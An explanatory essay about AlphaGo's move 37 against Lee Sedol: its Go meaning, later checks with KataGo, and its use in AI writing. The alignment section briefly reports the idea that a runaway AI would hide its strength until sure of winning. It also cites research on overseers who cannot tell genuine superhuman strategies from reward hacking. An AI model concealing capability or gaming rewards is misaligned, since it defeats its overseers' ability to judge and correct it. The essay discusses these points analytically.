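# Move 37: what AlphaGo's famous move shows about judging decisions by AI that is better than human experts

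## What was move 37, and how did the experts react?

Move 37 was the 37th move in the second game of the match between the computer program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional at the board game Go, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on a point that strong players learn to avoid. Some experts at first thought the move was a blunder, or that the man placing the program's stones had misplaced this one. AlphaGo won the game, and writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the move as an example of a machine's decision that human experts could not understand when they saw it.

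DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo and arranged the five-game match, which had a prize of one million dollars. Lee held nine dan, the highest professional rank, and had won 18 world titles. Most professionals expected him to win easily. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, but people who studied those games gave it only a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game against Lee, according to *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a University of Toronto interview with Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who had worked on the program. Hajin Lee, a professional and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, instead rated the two players' chances as equal, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day.

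### The rule that the move broke

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures them and removes them from the board. The aim is to hold more of the board than the opponent at the end. Under the Chinese rules of this match, players count their own stones and the empty points those stones enclose, called territory. White gets 7.5 extra points (the *komi*) because Black moved first.

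Players count lines from the edge, so the outermost line is the first. Early stones mostly go on the third and fourth lines, where the edge of the board helps enclose territory. A stone on the third line is good for securing territory. A stone on the fourth gives up some of that security for influence, meaning the help that stones facing the open centre will give in later fights. Players spend much of the opening trading between territory and influence.

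A shoulder hit is one such trade. Black places a stone diagonally next to a white stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down. If the white stone is on the third line and Black's is on the fourth, White will usually crawl along the third line while Black extends along the fourth. White gets a strip of territory two lines deep and Black gets a wall facing the middle of the board, which players regard as a fair exchange. If both stones are one line higher, White gets a strip three lines deep, which is 50% more territory for every step, and Black's wall faces less of the centre. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the objection was that a move meant to reduce the opponent's territory seemed to give him territory.

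AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, halfway up the board on the fifth line from the right edge. The move was a shoulder hit against a white stone on the fourth line. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and was in Seoul for the match, later recalled that Go players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reprints his recollection.

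The rule was a judgement about how much a player should give up, and not everyone had agreed with it. In emeraldemon's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, on a forum for Go players, one member pointed out that Takemiya, a nine-dan professional, had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line when he was building a huge centre, and would probably approve. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the same day, lists two earlier unusual moves in the game. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals would always have extended first. At move 15, it made a threat to cut that players normally save for much later. Kierulf called the shoulder hit "creative" and thought it made sense of that early threat.

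### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo learned Go using neural networks, which are layered computations with many internal connections that training adjusts to improve the outputs. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes three stages of training. In the first, a policy network went through 30 million positions from 160,000 human games, and after each position the training procedure adjusted the network to make the human's move more probable. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. AlphaGo played against itself and was rewarded for winning, so training strengthened whatever had led to wins. The third stage used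 30 million positions from this self-play to train a value network, which takes a position and estimates a player's win probability, the chance of winning from there.

During a game, the two networks guided AlphaGo's search for a move. A player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can go through all the continuations. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, called its prior, and the search tried moves with high priors first. It followed them through likely replies, used the value network to score the resulting positions, played some lines out to the end of the game, and credited the results to the move that had started the line. A move that kept scoring well got more of the search, even if its prior was low. Maddison told the University of Toronto that AlphaGo could in this way "overwhelm" the human-like preferences the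 search started with. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by 50. Anyone who judges a move by the points it gives away is therefore measuring something AlphaGo was not built to maximise.

### The reactions

Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move. He had gone out to smoke, according to the technology outlet Gigaom. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team and a strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones by hand. Silver says some Go players were so shocked that they wondered whether Huang had made a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, also writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took the move for an error.

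One member of emeraldemon's thread had seen comments that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and some colleagues had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it at the level of a four- or five-dan professional. The member asked whether that move was the shoulder hit. After the game, another member replied that Gu Li and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism.

In DeepMind's London office, a group of employees who had helped build AlphaGo followed the game with commentary from Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew both Go and the program well. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, described the scene in an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues. Baker was taken aback by the move and paused. He then tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had chosen it, and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. Although the group knew how AlphaGo had learned, they spent the next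 hour or two debating what its plan was or could be, unsure how the game would unfold. Many of them could not explain what had surprised Baker, and Lanctot says he grasped how unexpected the move had been only when he saw the articles about it and the printed T-shirts.

Lee came back, saw the move and reportedly thought for 12 to 15 minutes, up to an eighth of the two hours he had for the whole game. Fan Hui, who knew AlphaGo's play better than almost any other professional after losing to it himself, called the move strange but beautiful. Expert opinion changed in the same order, first finding the move strange and later beautiful.

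Michael Redmond, the nine-dan professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the shoulder hit had really taken him by surprise, and that he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. He was surprised partly because of how AlphaGo had played before. Its openings against Fan Hui had struck him as "too orthodox", and in the first game against Lee he had seen strong play but nothing he would call original. He called the second game exquisite.

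Although the story is famous, it is hard to establish how widely professionals believed that the move was a blunder. Silver's recollection comes from a 2020 interview, and those of Lanctot and Hassabis appeared in 2026. All three men worked on AlphaGo or ran the company that made it. The report about Gu Li is hearsay. Redmond spoke within a day, but by then he knew who had won. In all these accounts the move came as a surprise, but there is much less evidence of how confident anyone was that it was bad, or how long that belief lasted.

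### One in ten thousand

Almost every retelling of the move includes the figure of one in ten thousand, which was already circulating the day after the game. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had "dug into the files" and found the possibility of playing the move to be about one in ten thousand. He said the move had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of variations made it the first choice, but added that he still did not really understand the mechanics. After the match, Google published DeepMind's own version, in which the number described human play. On the company's data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human".

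The two statements are consistent because the one-in-ten-thousand figure is a prior from the policy network. That network learned by imitating people, so the probability it gives a point is an estimate of how often a strong human player would put a stone there, not a count of actual players' choices. The estimate is still strikingly low. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player who chose an empty point at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's probability for the move was roughly thirty times lower than that, as one would expect for a point that players have been taught to avoid.

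The figure of one in ten thousand refers to the probability that a human would play the move, not to how good the move was. AlphaGo estimated that probability separately from the probability of winning after the move. The chance of a human playing a move is tiny both for a pointless stone in the corner and for an excellent move that nobody has thought of, so only the probability of winning distinguishes them. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, and Maddison explained in his interview that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that anyone would play it.

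A later retelling on Google Arts & Culture preserves the number and its meaning, giving the chance "of a player selecting that move" as one in ten thousand.

### The end of the game and of the match

The second game lasted nearly five hours. Both sides used up their two hours and went into overtime, which gives each player a few 60-second periods. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee resigned a few points behind, in his last overtime period, while AlphaGo was still in its first, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

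At the press conference, Lee said he was speechless and had never felt he was leading. The experts disagreed about why he lost. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. DeepMind's running report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), includes a comment from Yoo Changhyuk, a nine-dan professional who commentated in Korean, who blamed mistakes Lee made in overtime after playing safe. A member of the Go forum wrote that neither Lee nor the other commentators had yet identified a real error by him.

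AlphaGo clinched the match by winning the third game on 12 March. The remaining two games went ahead as planned. Lee won the fourth on 13 March, and AlphaGo won the fifth on 15 March, for a final score of 4–1.

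## How good was the move?

Later programs rate move 37 as a good move, but they rate several others available to AlphaGo about as highly. The move's reputation is much greater than that. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that it "proved to be decisive", and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Silver, in a recollection that Dharna and colleagues reprint, called the move brilliant and said it made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that "ended up winning the game".

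Claims made in March 2016 were more modest. In his running report, Hassabis credited AlphaGo with "a number of creative moves" in the second game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay posted the day after the game, said flatly that in analytical terms the shoulder hit did not win the game.

The stone was useful. According to the essay, Lee felt he had to defend the top of the board and answered at P11 instead of crawling along the fourth line, and towards the end of the game AlphaGo forced him back two rows on the right side. Kierulf, who thought the move justified AlphaGo's early threat to cut, noted that Black ended up with ten points of territory there. But many stones turn out to be useful a hundred moves later. Calling this one decisive implies that AlphaGo would have done clearly worse by playing elsewhere, and a stronger program can test that.

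### How to check a move with a stronger program

An analyst sets up the position just before the move and lets the stronger program search it. The program gives each move it considers a win probability, and KataGo, a strong open-source program developed after AlphaGo, also estimates the final score. The analyst then compares two numbers:

*cost of a move = value of the best move available − value of the move played*

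If Black's chance of winning is 52% after the best move and 49% after the move actually played, the move played was worse by three percentage points. Go programs like AlphaGo mostly search moves that look promising, so their estimate for a neglected move can be badly off. The analyst can get a better estimate by putting the neglected move on the board and running a new search from there.

A player's own move can never raise an accurate win probability, because that probability already accounts for the player's best move. Playing the best move leaves it unchanged, and only an opponent's mistake can raise it. If a program's estimate jumps after a player's own good move, the program had undervalued that move beforehand.

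A great move therefore appears as a wide gap between the best move and the second best, not as a gain. The gap is what the player would have lost by playing the second-best move instead. If it is 30 points, the move decides the game, but if it is close to zero, the move is correct and the player could have done without it. Hassabis and Silver's claim is about this gap, whereas the commentators who suspected a blunder were judging how much move 37 lost compared with the best move.

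Win probability and expected score can lead to different judgments of the same move. A player who is far ahead can give up five points with almost no effect on the chance of winning, but in a close game the same five points may decide the result. Both numbers are also estimates of what would happen if the two sides played on at the program's own level. KataGo's main developer has pointed out that a small advantage in the opening matters between top programs, but between humans, later swings in the game usually outweigh it.

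### What KataGo makes of move 37

KataGo is suitable for checking the move because it plays better than any human, though not enormously better than the best professional. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against it in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Programs also soon became much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee in 2016. Go Magic cites estimates that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program from the following year, was about three stones stronger.

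AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviews the game with KataGo. KataGo would have made another exchange (a move and the opponent's reply) first, then played the same shoulder hit. By this account, AlphaGo had the right idea but played it slightly early.

KataGo's main developer, who describes himself as an expert amateur rather than a master, reports that the program's evaluation changes little over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. He says that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options that were about equally good, so the shoulder hit was neither the only good move nor clearly the best. Another person who ran KataGo on the game similarly judged the move very good but slightly short of optimal, and found that it did not change the probability of victory. By the method above, both the cost and the gap were small, though the developer did not give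 percentages for either.

The developer did say that a recent KataGo network gives the shoulder hit a prior of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times the one in ten thousand that AlphaGo's network gave it. The two figures estimate different things, because KataGo's network learns from games KataGo plays against itself, and its prior predicts what KataGo's own search will prefer. He takes the high figure as evidence that the move rests on judgement of the whole board and doesn't need deep calculation.

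DeepMind published its own analysis in September 2016. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Fan Hui prepared it with two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The commentaries include the win probabilities that AlphaGo computed as it played. For example, DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, the volume on the fifth game, puts AlphaGo's chance at 56% after White's 26th move. These figures show when AlphaGo's estimate rose or fell, but they are not an independent test of move 37, because AlphaGo used those same estimates to choose the move.

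### Who was ahead?

If move 37 changed little, other moves must have decided the game. Later programs have found mistakes by both players well before it. In *O Meien on AlphaGo*, a forum discussion of a professional's book about the match, Bill Spight went through the opening with ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook. By ELF's estimates, move 9 lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning by seven percentage points, and move 15, the early threat to cut, lowered it by five. ELF also rated Lee's move 12 as a slight mistake and his move 16, which simply connected his stones against the threat, as a loss of ten and a half points compared with its top choice, a counter-threat.

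These losses nearly cancel out. On the day of the game, neither Lee nor the commentators had identified a real error in his play, but by ELF's estimate he had made one on his eighth move.

Like move 37, move 15 of the same game surprised professionals and broke what O Meien, the book's author, called "standard theory". He reports that top professionals quickly took it up. According to another member of the forum, later versions of AlphaGo rated it a bad move if White finds the counter-threat. Professionals came to admire both moves, but only move 37 has held up well under stronger analysis.

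Go Magic describes the position before move 37 as balanced, which fits ELF's figures. According to the DeepMind commentaries, White generally had the advantage in AlphaGo's data, so Lee, who played White, may even have started the game with a slight edge. Accounts of the game after move 37 differ. The *Stonefight* essay cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches, which conflicts with both his own impression of the game and AlphaGo's reported confidence from the midway point.

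The human estimates of the second game may be unreliable, since commentators seem to have misread the first. According to Go Magic, they called the position in that game comfortable for Lee, whereas modern analysis has AlphaGo comfortable from very early on. The British Go Association reported at the time that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in some of the middle-game play in the centre. Most plausibly, the second game was close through the opening and remained close after move 37, and Lee fell behind gradually afterwards. None of these accounts shows exactly when he fell behind.

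### What the experts got wrong

The commentators who took move 37 for a blunder were wrong only in thinking that it substantially weakened AlphaGo's position. By KataGo's estimate, the move was sound and weakened the position hardly at all.

They had not overlooked a winning move, although the story is often told that way. If a professional with the power to veto one of AlphaGo's moves had vetoed this one, AlphaGo's chances of winning would have stayed nearly the same, because other moves were about as good. Vetoing a move that was 30 points better than any alternative would have greatly reduced its chances. Yet an expert might object to both moves in the same words, with the same confidence.

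The reason the experts misjudged this position is also fairly clear. KataGo's developer says that the possible continuations and the shapes they produce are not complicated, but that it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board. Professionals in 2016 had no experience suggesting that such an exchange could be good in a position like this one. The developer sees the gap between them and AlphaGo as one of degree, much like the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional, some of whose moves the amateur would also fail to consider.

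### What later programs cannot settle

KataGo is a better judge than the commentators were, but nobody can calculate the true value of a position with 36 stones on a full-sized board. KataGo sometimes makes mistakes even in endgame positions that can be solved exactly. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis that tested it against an exact solver in such positions, found that it succeeded 90.8% of the time.

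Agreement between several programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs trained in similar ways can share a blind spot. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous Go problem that modern programs all failed. KataGo's developer trained the program on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors, to see whether it could learn it. A program can also be wrong when it is highly confident. In one game in *Adversarial policies in Go*, a program estimated its chance of winning at 91% against an opponent trained to exploit it, and 25 moves later the opponent captured its group.

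These failures give little reason to doubt move 37. According to KataGo's developer, programs are weakest in sharp fights, where the result depends on one exact sequence and a human professional can still occasionally out-calculate them. They are strongest in positions with many reasonable moves and small trade-offs. The shoulder hit belongs to the second type, since no critical tactics depend on it, so it is very unlikely to have been a blunder.

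The exact ranking of the candidate moves is less certain. ELF and AlphaGo differed by five to seven points on ordinary opening moves in this game, and Spight warned against treating either program's numbers as definitive. If the leading candidates at move 37 are closer together than that, which one comes out best depends more on the program used to check them than on the position.

KataGo also cannot measure the move's effect on Lee, because its estimates assume two players who feel no shock and do not run short of time. The *Stonefight* essay argues that the move was a blow in human terms. It compares Lee with Garry Kasparov, who by its own calculations played 200 rating points below his usual form against the chess computer Deep Blue. In chess, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player should score about 76%, so an effect of that size would be much larger than any difference between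 AlphaGo's candidate moves.

In the last quarter of the game, Lee seemed to make mistakes because he was short of time. His long pause over move 37 could have contributed, so the move could have helped AlphaGo win even if it was no better on the board than the alternatives. But the pause used only a small part of his time, and AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it with a steady advantage in that last quarter. If that evaluation was right, Lee was already behind when his time ran short.

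## How did the move become a standard example in writing about AI?

The move took on a wider meaning before the match had finished. On 12 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won the third game, Blay called it "a symbol for this whole event" in a personal blog post, *Some questions after move 37*. Blay compared it with a move the chess computer Deep Blue made against Garry Kasparov in 1997. In their second game, Kasparov offered a pawn as bait, and at move 36 Deep Blue played a patient strategic move instead of taking it. Kasparov recognised this as the move a good human player would have chosen, and he accused IBM, which had built the computer, of secretly having a person intervene. Blay thought such an accusation would be absurd about move 37, because no human observer understood why AlphaGo had played it.

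Blay then imagined a medical program that recommends treatments for reasons doctors don't understand, and asked whether they would trust its "move 37s" or assume that it had made a mistake. They might follow the advice and harm a patient, or reject it and discover the cancer too late. Two days after the game, Blay was already using the move's name as a common noun for machine advice that looks wrong and may be right.

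Blay was more careful about the move itself than many later writers. Blay wrote in the post that its merits were still under debate, and that it might have been one of several moves open to a program already sure of winning. KataGo's analysis shows that AlphaGo did have several moves that were about equally good, but that the game was still close.

### Three claims from one move

Writers have since used move 37 to support three different claims: that machines can originate ideas, that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond anything in its human data, and that experts cannot judge what such systems do. Many texts make two or all three of these claims as if they were the same.

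An AI's decision can be new to experts and still easy for them to judge. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes William Lee, a leading player of the team video game Dota 2 who had lost to OpenAI's program OpenAI Five. He said that the program did things he had never seen anyone do and that players now copied its style. One of its plays made sense to him as soon as he saw it, and he wondered why people weren't already doing it. A decision can also be hard to judge without being original, as when an expert cannot check a very long but routine calculation.

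Move 37 is fairly good evidence of originality. AlphaGo estimated that a human would hardly ever play there, and KataGo rates the move as sound. But the move departed less from human play than the story suggests, since Takemiya had made reducing moves even higher up the board.

The move is harder to interpret as evidence about reinforcement learning. The network trained on human games gave it a near-zero probability, so imitation alone did not produce it. But the game does not show how much AlphaGo's self-play contributed and how much its search did. KataGo is cleaner evidence, since its network learned from its own games and gives the shoulder hit a high probability before any search. Training of this kind, which itself uses search, can evidently lead a network to favor the move. Hassabis also points to AlphaGo Zero, which started from completely random play and became arguably the strongest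 player in history.

The evidence about experts is mostly about their first impressions. It shows that an expert can misjudge an unfamiliar move on first seeing it during a game, but not that experts would keep misjudging it if they had more time and a strong program of their own.

### The first use in writing about alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, wrote about the match in the same week. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) is probably the earliest example. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the essay after the second game and posted it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, republished it on 15 March.

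The essay uses the first two games as wholes for its evidence and never mentions move 37. In those games, professionals thought for a long time that Lee was doing well, and they thought that play "eventually" shifted towards AlphaGo. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been steadily falling behind without the professionals seeing it. He argued that people who think they have spotted a mistake by a much stronger player should suspect themselves first. Move 37 suits that argument better than the games do, because it is a single decision that experts doubted and a later program can check.

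AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated the essay, and that nobody would know for several years what truly superhuman Go looked like. The example therefore entered alignment writing with a warning that later writers who cite move 37 have seldom repeated.

Yudkowsky and Blay also both noticed that spectators expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead, which AlphaGo did not need because its goal was to win by any margin. Yudkowsky saw this as an example of how a system that optimises hard for a stated goal can discard features that people assumed would come with that goal. Blay remarked that a runaway AI would also hide its strength until it was certain of winning. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's apparent modesty was an accident of the game, because the program probably had no model of human beings.

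### Trust and explanation

Over the next few years, the move became an example in arguments about opaque software. Kartik Hosanagar retells the story in *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence*, excerpted in Founding Fuel. He calls it in some ways "an utterly human move", creative and unpredictable in a way people do not expect of machines. He finds it unusual because AlphaGo's developers could not understand it, let alone program it.

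From this he derives a "predictability-resilience paradox." A designer can write explicit rules, which make a system predictable but unable to handle situations the rules do not cover, or train it on messy real-world data, which makes it more resilient but harder to predict. Hosanagar expects the second approach to win, even for decisions as serious as a doctor's. He concedes that people also act for reasons nobody can reconstruct, as when a pilot pulls the control wheel instead of pushing it, but thinks most people would not accept the same from a computer.

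His emphasis on the developers is slightly misplaced. They were not top professionals and would have struggled to explain many of Lee's moves too. Fan Hui and Michael Redmond's surprise is more significant, because explaining strange moves was part of their job.

Andrulis and colleagues, at the German company Aleph Alpha and the University of Duisburg-Essen, focus on what such moves mean for human experts. They cite "turn 37 of game 2" as a superhuman strategy and say that it resulted in AlphaGo's victory, a stronger claim than KataGo's analysis supports. They also quote DeepMind's claim on its website that AlphaGo's "inventive winning moves" were "so surprising that they upended hundreds of years of wisdom". They expect reinforcement learning to produce similar surprises in industry and other practical settings, where nobody can try out a strategy thousands of times before relying on it.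 A human expert would then have to delegate a decision without being able to verify it.

Their criticism of existing research on explanation is sharper than their account of the game. Much of that research assumes that the expert understands the problem and can easily recognise the right action, so an explanation only has to show how the program reached it. With move 37, the experts' idea of the right action was in doubt. Highlighting the stones that most influenced AlphaGo would not have shown Redmond why a wall on the fifth line was worth having.

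Andrulis and colleagues instead call for explanations in the terms of the expert's own field. They borrow these from scenario planning, a method businesses use to prepare for uncertain futures. The system would show which future it expects, what would happen if circumstances changed, how risky its plan is, and how much the present situation differs from anything in its training. They propose these as requirements and have not built or tested such a system. They leave open whether such explanations are possible for superhuman strategies.

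### What strategists saw in the match

Chinese military writers took more from AlphaGo's victory than from any one move. Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied Chinese military writings about AI and reported her findings in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) and, at greater length, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania found that a game had deeply influenced its thinking on AI. Lee's defeat led to high-level seminars and symposiums. On 2 April 2016, less than three weeks after the last game, a Chinese military journal published a summary of a workshop on the match and command decision-making.

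Chinese strategists concluded that a machine could do the kind of complex analysis that war requires, and might do it better than a human. One commentary that Kania quotes compares the Go board to the battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. A department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called for using AI in planning and operational command.

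Some writers went further and predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human thought. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop", where they can take part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority but take no part in most individual decisions.

Kania bases her account on AlphaGo's victories over Lee and then, in May 2017, over the Chinese champion Ke Jie. She mentions creative tactics and reports Ke's remark that some of AlphaGo's moves "would never happen in a human to human match", but her evidence does not depend on move 37.

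Alignment writers and these strategists start from a similar premise, that machines may make better decisions than people can follow. Alignment writers see this as a reason to worry about control, while the strategists see it partly as a reason to let machines decide more. The strategists' argument also relies heavily on speed, but move 37 has no bearing on that. AlphaGo's advantage over the commentators was in judging the position, and slower play would not have removed it.

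The comparison between Go and war has other weaknesses. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo could practise against itself without limit, while a general has none of these advantages. Kania notes that the Chinese military might struggle even to collect the training data it would need on its own and its adversaries' forces. She describes some of the enthusiasm as "perhaps irrational", and says Chinese military writers themselves warned that AI is not "all powerful". Views within the armed forces probably differed, and she found no formal strategy for AI at the time.

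AlphaGo's effect on civilian policy is easier to overstate. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, worries about the superiority of Western AI, which AlphaGo had demonstrated, partly prompted the Chinese government's decision to support AI strongly. Here too the victory matters more than the moves, because it makes little difference to a government worried about falling behind whether its rival's program won with strange moves or ordinary ones.

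The favourite example in American writing about strategy came from chess. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, wrote a 2019 essay with Eric Schmidt, once head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019), they discuss AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which taught itself chess. They write that its moves seemed "counterintuitive, if not simply wrong" to both people and human-trained machines. They ask what reality AlphaZero had explored, and whether AI will expand the reality that people know. This is the strongest form of the claim that AI can be original, and it rests on the fact that experts misjudged the moves.

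Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher developed the argument in their book *The Age of AI*, and the publisher's description of it begins with AlphaZero's chess. AlphaGo appears in *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), an extract on military brinkmanship that Newsweek printed, as a program that wins by forming "not-quite-human concepts" of its game. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out a change of tone. Kissinger, writing alone, had earlier warned that AI would make mistakes faster than humans and of greater magnitude, but the reviewer could not find that warning in the book.

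Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* applies this line of thought to military strategy. Strategists used to count ships and missile silos to work out probable outcomes. If computation becomes too fast and complex for people to grasp, and cyberattacks can come from untraceable addresses, nobody can say how large an advantage is enough to be safe. This is a serious problem for deterrence, but it would exist even if no Go program had ever played a surprising move.

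The case studies in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* run from Mesopotamian livestock tablets to AlphaGo's move 37, according to *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, on Pedro Doria's wiki. The book's thesis is that AI is the first information technology to act as an agent, making decisions that the people nominally in control may not understand. In Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari says that AI should stand for "alien intelligence" because it processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans.

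Harari's political warning is about AI decisions that nobody understands and that really are bad, whereas in the usual story of move 37 the machine's decision looks wrong and turns out to be right. He told Gardels that AI is "very, very fallible", and that a dictatorship which ran everything through one system would have no way to correct its mistakes.

### A warning and a celebration from the same company

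Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind have since made that worry more precise. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) cite move 37 as a move that baffled top players and whose value a human overseer, the person judging the system's actions, could not have seen in advance. They compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight, and take AlphaGo as proof that systems trained by reinforcement learning will move outside it.

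Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is "perfectly specified", meaning that a win is exactly what the designers wanted. Most retellings leave out this condition, and most tasks have no such reward. When a system trained on an imperfect reward does something incomprehensible, it may have found a good strategy that people had missed, or a bad strategy that happens to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can generally tell which has happened, and their proposed training method gives up some brilliant surprises to avoid harmful ones.

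The paper, like most others, exaggerates how advantageous the move was. Its argument still holds, because it requires only a sound move that the overseer could not recognize as sound. The argument also repeats the point about goals that Yudkowsky and Blay had made in the first week.

Later in 2025, a member of an online forum where alignment researchers write admitted using "Move 37" for some time as shorthand for AI that has creative and very effective ideas no human would consider. The phrase often also implied that reinforcement learning has some secret ingredient that imitation lacks. But the writer had never played Go, knew the move only from second-hand accounts, and offered up to $100 for an explanation that would let a beginner look at similar positions and say where such a move would work.

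The writer asked because, if people can understand most machine strategies once someone explains them, developers could insist on explanations without losing much performance. Move 37 seemed the closest thing to a counterexample. KataGo's main developer replied that a verbal explanation probably could not convey the move, because it depends so much on intuition.

Another member compared the move to "let them eat cake", which Marie Antoinette never said but which still conveys something about her time. KataGo's developer broadly agreed, calling the move shorthand for a concept, though neither the best example of it nor a terrible one. That is a reasonable defence of using the phrase in conversation, but it works less well in an argument, where a reader may take the move as evidence that the concept is true.

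The company's public account is much more positive than its researchers' paper. On the tenth anniversary of the game, in March 2026, Hassabis wrote that the move showed AlphaGo's ability to "go beyond mimicking human experts", which combines the claims about originality and training. He called it a sign that DeepMind had the techniques to start on real scientific problems, and credited a later system, AlphaEvolve, with a "Move 37 moment" in mathematics. He did not discuss there whether people can judge such systems.

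Hassabis does limit the originality claim. He thinks "true original invention will require something more" than a new strategy, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. In a statement on the same page, Lee Sedol describes AlphaGo in general as a "roadmap from the future" and does not mention Move 37, which made him think for so long.

### Why this move?

AlphaGo and its successors have played many other surprising moves, and KataGo's developer says that later discoveries by Go programs have had a much bigger effect on how professionals play than move 37 has. A newer version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against human players, many of whom were in a very bad position by the end of the opening. None of those games produced an example that people outside Go still use.

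Over 200 million people watched the match in which AlphaGo played Move 37, according to Hassabis. Kania reports that when a stronger AlphaGo played Ke Jie the following year, Chinese censors forbade websites to stream the games live. People in China, perhaps the most interested audience, therefore could not watch in the same way.

The broadcasts also recorded experts being wrong. According to Founding Fuel, one commentator said "I thought it was a mistake" within seconds. A Go player who followed the English broadcast recalls Redmond placing the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. These live reactions are better evidence of disbelief than recollections from years later. Most other machine achievements have no similar record. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, far exceeds human intuition,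 but no human experts predicted protein shapes by eye, so there were no expert judgments for its results to contradict on air.

Journalists could then quote the figure of one in ten thousand, which is easily mistaken for a measure of genius. The figure alone cannot explain the move's fame, because Lee's move 78 had the same odds. That move is well known among Go players but has not become a standard example of anything in AI, because people already expect brilliant moves from a human champion.

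The name also helped, because "Move 37" is short and a writer can use it without knowing what a shoulder hit is. Move 15 of the same game also impressed professionals, but a writer describing it would have to explain a threat to cut and why players save that threat for later.

Finally, the result came quickly. Anyone who doubted the move in the afternoon saw AlphaGo win the same day, whereas a doctor who doubts a machine's advice may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never learn. The win made the experts' error look much larger than KataGo's analysis suggests, because spectators credited the strangest move with the victory. If Lee had won the second game, commentators might well have blamed move 37 for AlphaGo's defeat.

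## If an expert sees a mistake in a stronger player's move, who is probably right?

The commentators who doubted move 37 had to judge it before anyone knew how the game would end. They read the board and thought the move was bad, but AlphaGo's results so far were a reason to think it might know better. In his March 2016 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people in this position should nearly always side with the stronger player. He had to weaken the claim within days, but his reasoning still helps explain how much weight an expert's objection deserves, and when it deserves very little.

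### Instrumental efficiency

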